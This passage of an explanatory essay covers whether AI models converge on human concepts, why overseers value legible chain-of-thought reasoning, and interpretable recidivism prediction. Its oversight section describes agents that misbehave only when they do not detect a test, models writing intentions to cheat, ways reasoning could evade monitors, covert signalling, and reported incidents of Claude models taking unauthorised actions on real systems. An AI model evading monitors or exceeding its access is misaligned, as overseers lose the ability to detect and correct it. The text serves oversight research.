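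They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved that convergence occurs in an idealised world where pictures and text both record every event without loss. There, certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up measuring the similarity of two observations a and b, apart from a constant, as

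log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. These probabilities depend on the events, not on how someone recorded them, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues give a real example using colours. They estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. But most pictures and captions do not record the same information. A caption can't fully convey the sight of a solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues also limited their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a specialised system might do better with shortcuts that have little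 to do with reality.

### Retests in 2026

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such effects. Some similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions in their vectors. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck.

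To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recomputed the highest score. Repeating this many times showed what chance alone could produce. They then set a threshold τ that chance would rarely exceed and rescaled each real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below the threshold counted as zero. A perfect match still scores 1.

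Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the networks' overall patterns of similarity, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

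Huh and colleagues' main result therefore still holds, but it supports less than their theory predicts. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that the idealised proof implies networks agree on distances, while the neighbour measure ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested stricter forms of agreement on 204 pairs of models. When similarities had to match more closely, the scores fell and their connection with model size weakened.

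Another problem is that 1,024 pictures is a small collection. If it contains only two cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in any competent model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, so that much closer matches were available. The nearest neighbour of a car might now be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. For one pair of vision and language models, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 at the larger sizes, so using more data does not by itself explain the drop.

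When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, the score for pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The models' broad categories thus matched, but the arrangement of items within them differed. More detailed captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. With long captions, agreement between vision and language models on the full ordering of similarities was 51 to 58% of the level between two vision models.

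Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that newer ones did not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models, at least when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Poor captions may be partly responsible. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on several collections of pictures. With Wikipedia captions, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With careful human-written descriptions it was 0.66, and shortening these to a tenth of their length only reduced it to 0.59. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

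Herbst and colleagues found that the best agreement between vision and language models was above 0.3, about twice the highest score from 2024. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. However, the study used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so it too measured agreement on broad categories. The results restore the trend for coarse concepts but do not contradict the finding that agreement breaks down in the detail.

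Nearly all of this work concerns static images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict how an environment responds to actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored. These models are closer to the kind that, according to Richens and colleagues' theorem, capable agents must learn.

### Do better vision models become more like people?

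The neighbour scores compare one network with another. To find out whether networks converge on human concepts, researchers have to compare them with people, and they have done this most extensively for image recognition.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and 84 neural networks rely on to identify an object. In a game, people marked the parts that helped to identify the object. The researchers then calculated which pixels most affected each network's decisions. A score of 100% would mean that a network matched people as well as people matched one another.

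The network that best matched people, DenseNet121, scored 38%. Above that network's accuracy, more accurate networks matched people less well. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, about the same as a network that was 63% accurate. People tended to mark faces on animals and the working parts of tools, while the networks relied more on the background.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could understand single units in nine networks. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses, people were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Performance dropped sharply when the choices were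 harder.

Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to understand. None of the nine networks had more interpretable units than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1). The experiment therefore gives no sign that interpretability kept rising after that network, although Olah's curve would suggest such a rise for models below human level. Single units may be the wrong place to look, though, because a clear concept can be spread over many of them.

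Zimmermann and colleagues also found that networks whose decisions were more like people's did not have units that were easier to understand.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares networks with the brain by measuring how well they predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. Predictions improved as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that accuracy, the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Predictions got worse as accuracy rose further.

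Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings and found a similar reversal. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, was no better at predicting the neurons' activity than a small network from 2019.

This rise and fall looks like the later part of Olah's curve, where concepts become more alien as systems overtake people. But the unfamiliar features may just be bad ones. Some networks use watermarks and background textures, which can help on ImageNet without being useful elsewhere. In the discussion of Shah's prediction, one participant argued that the strange high-level concepts of ImageNet classifiers work only because the test is so narrow. The critic replied that merely poor concepts should resemble those of small children, and that concepts of a different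 kind would be evidence for a space with many dimensions.

Training networks to be more human-like gives some evidence on which explanation is right. Fel and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for relying on different pixels from the ones people had marked as important. For a vision transformer, a common type of network, this raised the match with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and increased accuracy by 4%. Another network became much more human-like but hardly more accurate. If the networks' original features had been better than human-like ones, replacing them should have made the networks less accurate.

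Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found something similar for concepts at different levels of generality. They asked people which of three pictures was the odd one out. When the pictures came from very different categories, standard vision models chose the same picture as most people in only 36 to 57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit, probably because of their colour, texture and background. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large 2025 model that handles both images and text, did only about as well as the better vision models.

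The researchers adjusted one model to imitate human judgements, used it to label many picture triplets, and fine-tuned other models on those labels. The fine-tuned models' agreement with people rose to between 66 and 69%, above the 62% agreement among people. The models also placed the lizards closer to other animals. They did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from one example each, and their accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

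These results count against the convergence claim for vision, since ordinary training did not produce the human hierarchy of concepts. They also count against the tradeoff claim, because imposing human concepts generally improved performance. However, the improved networks had information from people that the originals lacked, so they may have benefited from extra data as well as from human concepts. The experiments also measured similarity to human judgements, not how well people can follow a network's reasoning.

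### Agreement beyond human data

Huh and colleagues found that stronger vision models were more like one another, while Fel and colleagues found that vision models became less like people as their accuracy improved. The two groups measured different things, so both results can be true. Together they suggest that AI models can become more alike without converging on human concepts.

Even where models share human concepts, the cause may be their data. People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. Two networks trained on the results could agree because they learned from the same human choices, whether or not the world itself would lead them to those concepts. Koepke and colleagues say the agreement they found on broad categories is what one would expect from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to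 build systems that imitate people, so AI could become human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but rejects the inference that they are converging on an underlying reality of the kind Plato described. Shared structure in human descriptions would be enough to produce this alignment.

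The monkey recordings are harder to explain this way, because monkeys don't learn from captions. The match between their neurons and networks of moderate accuracy suggests that object recognition itself favours certain features. Even so, monkeys have visual systems much like ours, the photographs and labels came from people, and the match weakened as the networks improved.

It may not matter to overseers why an AI shares their concepts, as long as it does. Learning a human concept such as betrayal helps a language model predict what people write. This benefit is smaller for subjects people have seldom written about, and it disappears for patterns nobody has noticed. The picture-and-caption tests cannot cover those patterns, because every item in them is something a person photographed and described. A better test would use a system that learned without human examples and outperformed people.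 If it still developed human concepts, imitation could not be the reason.

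## Why overseers want legible reasoning, and what could replace it

Even if a machine could think well without human concepts, the people responsible for it might need it to use them. They have to decide what the system may do, notice when it goes wrong and find out why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Those who think oversight requires legibility argue that actions and outputs alone don't provide enough evidence.

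### Why watching behaviour is not enough

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a model that acts by using software tools, to maintain its payroll system. The company gives the agent n test tasks, and the agent does no harm in any of them. If it had a probability p of causing harm on each task, independently of the others, the probability of this clean record would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the company can be fairly confident that the agent causes harm on fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000. If copies of the agent do a million tasks a day, that still allows about 300 harmful ones daily.

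The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real work. An agent that never steals and an agent that steals only when it doesn't detect a test would have the same clean record, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of the summer, lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

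Studying a result more closely doesn't help if it is too hard for the reviewer to judge. If the agent delivers 50,000 lines of new tax software, the payroll manager can't judge it by reading the code. Legible reasoning replaces that one judgement with many smaller ones, such as judging the tax rule the agent relied on and its reason for changing how the program rounds. This fails if an important step depends on a concept the manager doesn't have time to learn.

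Reasoning can also reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that cheat in training or obey instructions planted by an attacker often write down their intention first, in sentences such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor, usually another AI model, can read such a sentence and block the transfer, whereas someone who checks only outcomes would find out after the money had gone.

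*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, and that the leading models it tested were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. Weak monitors also gained more from extra computing time when they could read the chain of thought. This matters because the overseer will often be weaker than the system it oversees.

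Text is also useful to investigators. In the summer of 2026, a security incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left one another tens of thousands of lines of notes and messages. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface*, points out that the logs of their reasoning were so large that only AI could analyse them. Even if people can understand each line of such a record, they must also trust the system that reads it all for them.

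### Having to write and tending to write

The main statement of the case for monitoring chains of thought is a paper by Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. They call monitoring imperfect but promising, and worth using alongside other safety methods.

Overseers have a specific reason to expect the chain of thought to be candid. When training rewards only the final answer, nothing directly penalises a model for what it writes before that answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

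They distinguish two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning. The first is necessity. A Transformer, the layered design behind nearly all leading language models, can't fit a long enough series of dependent steps into one forward pass, so it must write some of them out as text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out reasoning they could have done without writing.

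A clean chain of thought is strong evidence of safety only if the model would have to write out its reasoning to misbehave (necessity). A mere tendency to write it out (propensity) can still help a monitor catch bad behaviour. Copying an employee's bank details might take the payroll agent one simple step, which it could work out in its activations, so finding nothing suspicious in the text would be weak evidence that it had no such plan. Diverting money for months while keeping the accounts consistent would take much more planning. If the agent can't do that planning in its activations, some of it has to appear in writing, and a clean record would be strong evidence that the agent had no such plan.

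Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that overseers can miss harmful reasoning even when a model has to reason in text to complete a task. The text must contain some of the reasoning, but perhaps not the incriminating part. Models use words with their ordinary meanings because they first learned from human writing, but the architecture doesn't require this, and further training could change it. Some serious harms may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes tasks.

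*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns the idea of necessity into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer must show first that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and then that monitors can detect any that the chain of thought adds. The first part fails if the model can plan the harm in its activations, and the second if the text is unreadable or incomplete.

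Both parts depend on how developers build and train their models. Korbak and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English, and that training a model to produce nicer-looking reasoning could make that reasoning less accurate. New architectures might not need written reasoning. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

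### What the position paper asks of developers

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create standard measures of monitorability, publish the results in the documents that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer considering an architecture without readable reasoning should weigh the loss of monitorability and, if it releases the model, explain its decision.

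They think a developer could reasonably accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor if it is also much safer. Process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might produce such a model. They make no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who see it could report problems, but a company worried about its reputation might then train the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

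The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes up the request for standard measures in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants outsiders to verify how many sequential reasoning steps a company's models, including prototypes used only internally, can perform without showing them. Evaluators could do this without seeing the architectures, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

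### Needed for oversight, not for intelligence

None of this shows that intelligence needs legible reasoning. An aircraft can fly without the flight recorder that investigators need, and a system could likewise be highly capable but impossible to oversee properly. The oversight argument matters because of that possibility, since nobody would need to ask developers to preserve legibility if every capable system had to think legibly.

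Korbak and colleagues use "necessity" only to mean that a Transformer must write something down to complete a long series of steps. A network that could pass its activations back to its early layers would not face the same limit. Even a Transformer's architecture requires only that it write tokens, not that those tokens express concepts a person could understand.

The oversight argument gives developers a reason to accept a legibility tax, whatever its size. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes one form of this tax, in which a developer runs a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model can match the larger one's capability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall.

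### Mickens's case for guarantees without language

Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that overseers should not base their guarantees on reading a model's thoughts. He holds that translating words into activations and back loses information, so the words may not represent how the model thinks. He calls this linguistic illegibility.

The argument applies to the chain of thought, to a model's criticism of its own answers, and to probes, which search the activations for a concept people have named. If linguistic illegibility is always possible, none of these methods can be guaranteed to catch every case. Mickens concludes that a sandbox, the closed environment in which software runs, needs protections that work whatever the model thinks or writes.

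The main protection he proposes is taint tracking, in which the surrounding software labels any data the model produces. If another program copies the data or calculates something from it, the result keeps the label. The operators decide in advance which parts of the system the labelled data must never influence. In the payroll example, they could forbid it from affecting the account numbers used to pay wages. The agent's attempt to change an account number would then fail whether it had a criminal plan, misread an email or gave no reason at all.

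Mickens is right that a lossy translation can't support a perfect guarantee, but that doesn't establish how much the translation loses, and a monitor that misses some cases can still prevent harm. Korbak and colleagues also say that chains of thought are incomplete, so the two papers disagree mostly about how much to rely on monitoring. Mickens describes isolation as a floor beneath linguistic monitoring, which leaves room for monitoring too.

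### What the substitutes can establish

Isolation limits what a system can affect if its operators set it up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which they did not. During tests of hacking ability, an outside partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, the models were online, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, but found no further cases as serious.

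Mickens recommends that outsiders audit sandbox configurations, which might have caught this mistake. But isolation can't help when the work requires access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A log of network connections could reveal the security failure, but not that a model had reasoned its way into ignoring a warning sign.

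Taint tracking has a different weakness. Nobody can reliably follow a label through a neural network the way software follows one through an ordinary program. If the payroll agent reads one confidential salary and then writes a page of text, it is safest to assume that every word depends on the salary. A strict policy would stop the agent from sending the page outside the company, even if the page contained only a greeting. Any exception requires judging what the text reveals, which the method was meant to avoid.

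Overseers can also check each action as the agent attempts it. *Sapien*, a 2026 system, enforces rules on an agent's tool calls, the requests by which it sends emails, opens files or runs programs. The rules can depend on what the agent has done and learned. For instance, a company could let an agent email people outside the company only until it opens a salary file. In the developers' evaluation, the system tightly constrained even an agent that an attacker fully controlled, while still letting agents do useful work.

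Such rules cover only harms that someone can describe in terms of actions. Editing the tax code is the payroll agent's job, so a rule can't forbid it. An edit that underpays some workers looks much like a correct one, and whether it is sabotage or a mistake depends on why the agent made it.

Outcome tests can detect the underpayment because the company can compare wages with contracts. They work best when results are quick and measurable and mistakes are reversible. For a rare or irreversible disaster, the first informative failure may come too late.

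Formal verification offers the strongest assurance, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Researchers use it to prove properties such as noninterference, which means that one part of a system cannot affect another. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof, for a small programming language, that safe programs neither change nor depend on memory they cannot reach. Such proofs could make isolation much more trustworthy, and a checked proof can sometimes replace the need to understand a system's output.

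However, a proof about a program doesn't cover how a model uses the program. *PACE* (2026), another system for controlling agents, points out that a proof about code protects a secret only if the model's choice of inputs is also independent of the secret. Suppose the payroll agent knows whether the company plans layoffs, and a verified program prints the date in either blue or red. The agent could reveal the plan through its choice of colour, even though the program contains no error. Verification also needs an exact specification. "Never changes an account number" can be written as one, but nobody knows how to write one for "has the company's interests at heart".

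These methods can therefore replace legibility when overseers know in advance which outcomes or actions to prevent. They are much less useful for establishing what a system is trying to do, and so for predicting how it will use the freedom its work requires. Developers combine them with reading the system's reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that first probes a model's activations, then passes suspicious cases to AI reviewers and investigators, and finally to people who can respond.

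### How far present evidence goes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* combines such evidence into an overall judgement. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. The report bases this on several claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

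METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards or on training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

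The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its feedback.

Their verdict separates two beliefs that could reassure an overseer: that a system could not cause a catastrophe, and that it would not cause one even if it could. The evidence in 2026 mostly supported the first belief, which becomes harder to defend as models improve. The second requires knowledge of a system's aims, and legible reasoning is one of the few direct sources of that knowledge. An overseer could also believe that safeguards would stop a capable and badly motivated system, but the evidence could support this only if someone had tested the safeguards against such a system.

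METR had already reached a similar verdict on a different risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, in part because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later evidence that the model could not do the research.

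Outsiders may also be unable to check the evidence that reviewers see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

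## Predicting reoffending: a short rule against a secret score

The need for oversight can justify giving up some capability for legibility, but some tasks may not require that trade-off. In the best-known example, US judges and parole boards use software to estimate the risk that someone will commit another crime.

The most widely discussed program is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Equivant, the company that owns it, keeps its formula secret. By 2018, the justice system had used it to assess more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on such tools, explains that the score depends on 137 questions defendants are asked after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to prison. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk,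 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica published its data, so other researchers could test whether an open model would do as well.

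### The rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used complete records for 6,907 people from this data. About 46% of them faced a new criminal charge within two years, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 54% of the time. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), typically produced this model:

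1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Nothing else goes into the prediction. (The paper's opening example gives the second age range as 21 to 23.)

Unlike the engineers of expert systems, CORELS gets its rules from data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

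(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. They started with about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three conditions and 25 billion lists of five. CORELS avoids checking them all by calculating a limit on how well any continuation of an unfinished list could do, and dropping the list if a finished one already does better. When no unfinished lists remain, it has proved that no list built from these conditions does better on the training data than the best one found. CORELS usually finds that list within seconds and completes the proof in about ten minutes.

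To measure accuracy on new people, the researchers split the records into ten groups and tested on each group a list learned from the other nine. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. In a group of about 690 people, the gap amounts to three or four people, and chance typically shifts the accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Eight standard algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, also showed no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

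The comparison with COMPAS is mainly evidence about secrecy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company released it, as Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The comparison with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, is more relevant to the tradeoff between legibility and capability. It is an imperfect test because most of the standard algorithms ran on default settings and received ages only in broad bands, so tuning or exact ages might have improved them.

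### Two facts about a person

Even the short list uses more information than it needs. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula using only age and the number of prior convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues had already found a rule list that used the same two facts and was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

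Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online. These participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. When such different methods are almost equally accurate, the information available about each person is probably what limits them. If courts had much more informative records, a complex model might outperform the other methods.

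The rule list also makes it easier to investigate ProPublica's finding. CORELS made more false predictions of reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones, much as COMPAS did. Because its rules use only age, sex and prior offences, Angelino and colleagues could suggest a reason: Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A defence lawyer can challenge a particular rule, though being able to read the rules doesn't make them fair. Three facts are also easier to check than 137 answers. Rudin points out that if staff mistyped 1% of the answers, more than half of the COMPAS questionnaires would contain an error.

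### Breiman and Rudin on the tradeoff

Many researchers would have expected the complex models to predict more accurately. The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, argued for this view in his influential 2001 essay "Two Cultures". He contrasted statisticians who build a simple model of how nature produced the data with those who use any algorithm that predicts well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his conclusion that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

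Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. On one of his datasets, an interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the CORELS paper, argues that Hoadley's experience is the norm. In a 2018 paper, published in a journal in 2019, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. On such data, she writes, complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones once analysts have prepared the inputs well.

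Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models of the time were poor. Linear models are too rigid for many problems. For example, they must give each extra year of age the same effect, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Breiman's method for building decision trees chose one split at a time and could miss a better tree of the same size. Modern computers can search for the best small tree, or fit an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the results.

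Legibility can improve accuracy when people use what they learn from a model to fix the data. Rudin's team worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Comparing algorithms on a single fixed dataset would not measure this benefit.

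### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for these results uses another idea from Breiman's essay. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as every model f in a collection F for which

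L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

L is the share of training cases a model gets wrong, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the margin. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best.

CORELS produced two rule lists that are about equally accurate overall but classify some people differently. In about three of the ten test runs, it added a rule predicting a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with three prior offences is therefore high risk under the list with that rule and low risk under the list without it. The conflicting predictions are awkward for a court, but having more than one accurate model also gives it some freedom to choose one it can understand.

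A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. Imagine a million possible models, 1,000 of which are short enough to read, and suppose short models perform as well as the others on average. If the Rashomon set contains 10 of the million, the chance that at least one is short is about 1%. If it contains 10,000, about ten will be short, and the chance that none is short is less than 1 in 20,000.

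Short models might be systematically worse, so *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) relies on a different assumption, that simple functions can closely approximate complex ones. If the set includes all the near neighbours of some complex model, and one of those neighbours is simple, then the set contains a simple model.

Noisy outcomes enlarge the set because they shrink the differences between models. Suppose a complex model makes no errors, a short rule is wrong in 4% of cases and the margin is two percentage points. The short rule is outside the set. Now suppose that chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, as when someone unexpectedly finds a job and stays out of trouble. The complex model is now wrong 30% of the time. The short rule's error becomes

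0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.316

The gap has fallen from 4 percentage points to 1.6, which puts the short rule inside the set.

Noise also makes complex models harder to train, because they can fit accidents in the training data and then predict new cases less accurately. Semenova and colleagues argue that analysts who notice this will switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models are good. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, a standard test on held-out data favoured smaller decision trees. In 19 datasets, simpler classes contained a larger share of good models. But "good" here means close to the best model in the same class, and that best model may be poor. The argument still depends on the analyst finding that the simpler class predicts new cases at least as well as the complex one.

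"Noise" here means whatever the recorded inputs don't determine, which may not be pure chance. A future arrest might look random if the data cover only someone's age and criminal record, but less so if they also cover the person's job, friends and health. Better data can therefore remove the advantage that noise gives to simple models.

### Newer models for tables

Rudin wrote in a 2025 essay that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. Recent results from tabular foundation models make this hard to defend. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on a wide variety of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as examples and predict the labels of the other rows without further training.

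*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Predicting who will default resembles predicting who will reoffend, since both outcomes depend on events in people's lives that no table records. Each model's score is how often it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, scored 0.764. The best conventional method, CatBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, scored 0.750.

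On six large datasets with a default rate of 15%, logistic regression, a simple linear method that many lenders use as a reference, scored 0.716 against 0.783 for TabPFN-3. When the researchers removed most of the defaults, leaving a rate of 0.25%, logistic regression scored 0.689 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.718, while CatBoost fell below logistic regression. Logistic regression was better at predicting the overall default rate, with an average error close to zero. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, which matters to a bank deciding how much money to hold against losses.

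The gap is wider across tables in general. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In 2025, the top method listed was rated 1,569 and the best linear entry 919. By November 2026, foundation models such as Kumo-Tabular led the ranking, according to *TabAbax* (2026). *Seldon TFM family* (2026) puts another foundation model, LimiX-2, slightly ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

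The wins over linear models were not all narrow, although a high Elo rating can come from many narrow wins. In the 2025 ranking, the best method for each dataset had an error 31% lower, on average, than the best linear entry. This is strong evidence that choosing a linear model for its legibility reduces accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the additive models and optimised trees that Rudin recommends, which the credit study did not test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of additive models that found strong evidence against such a tradeoff.

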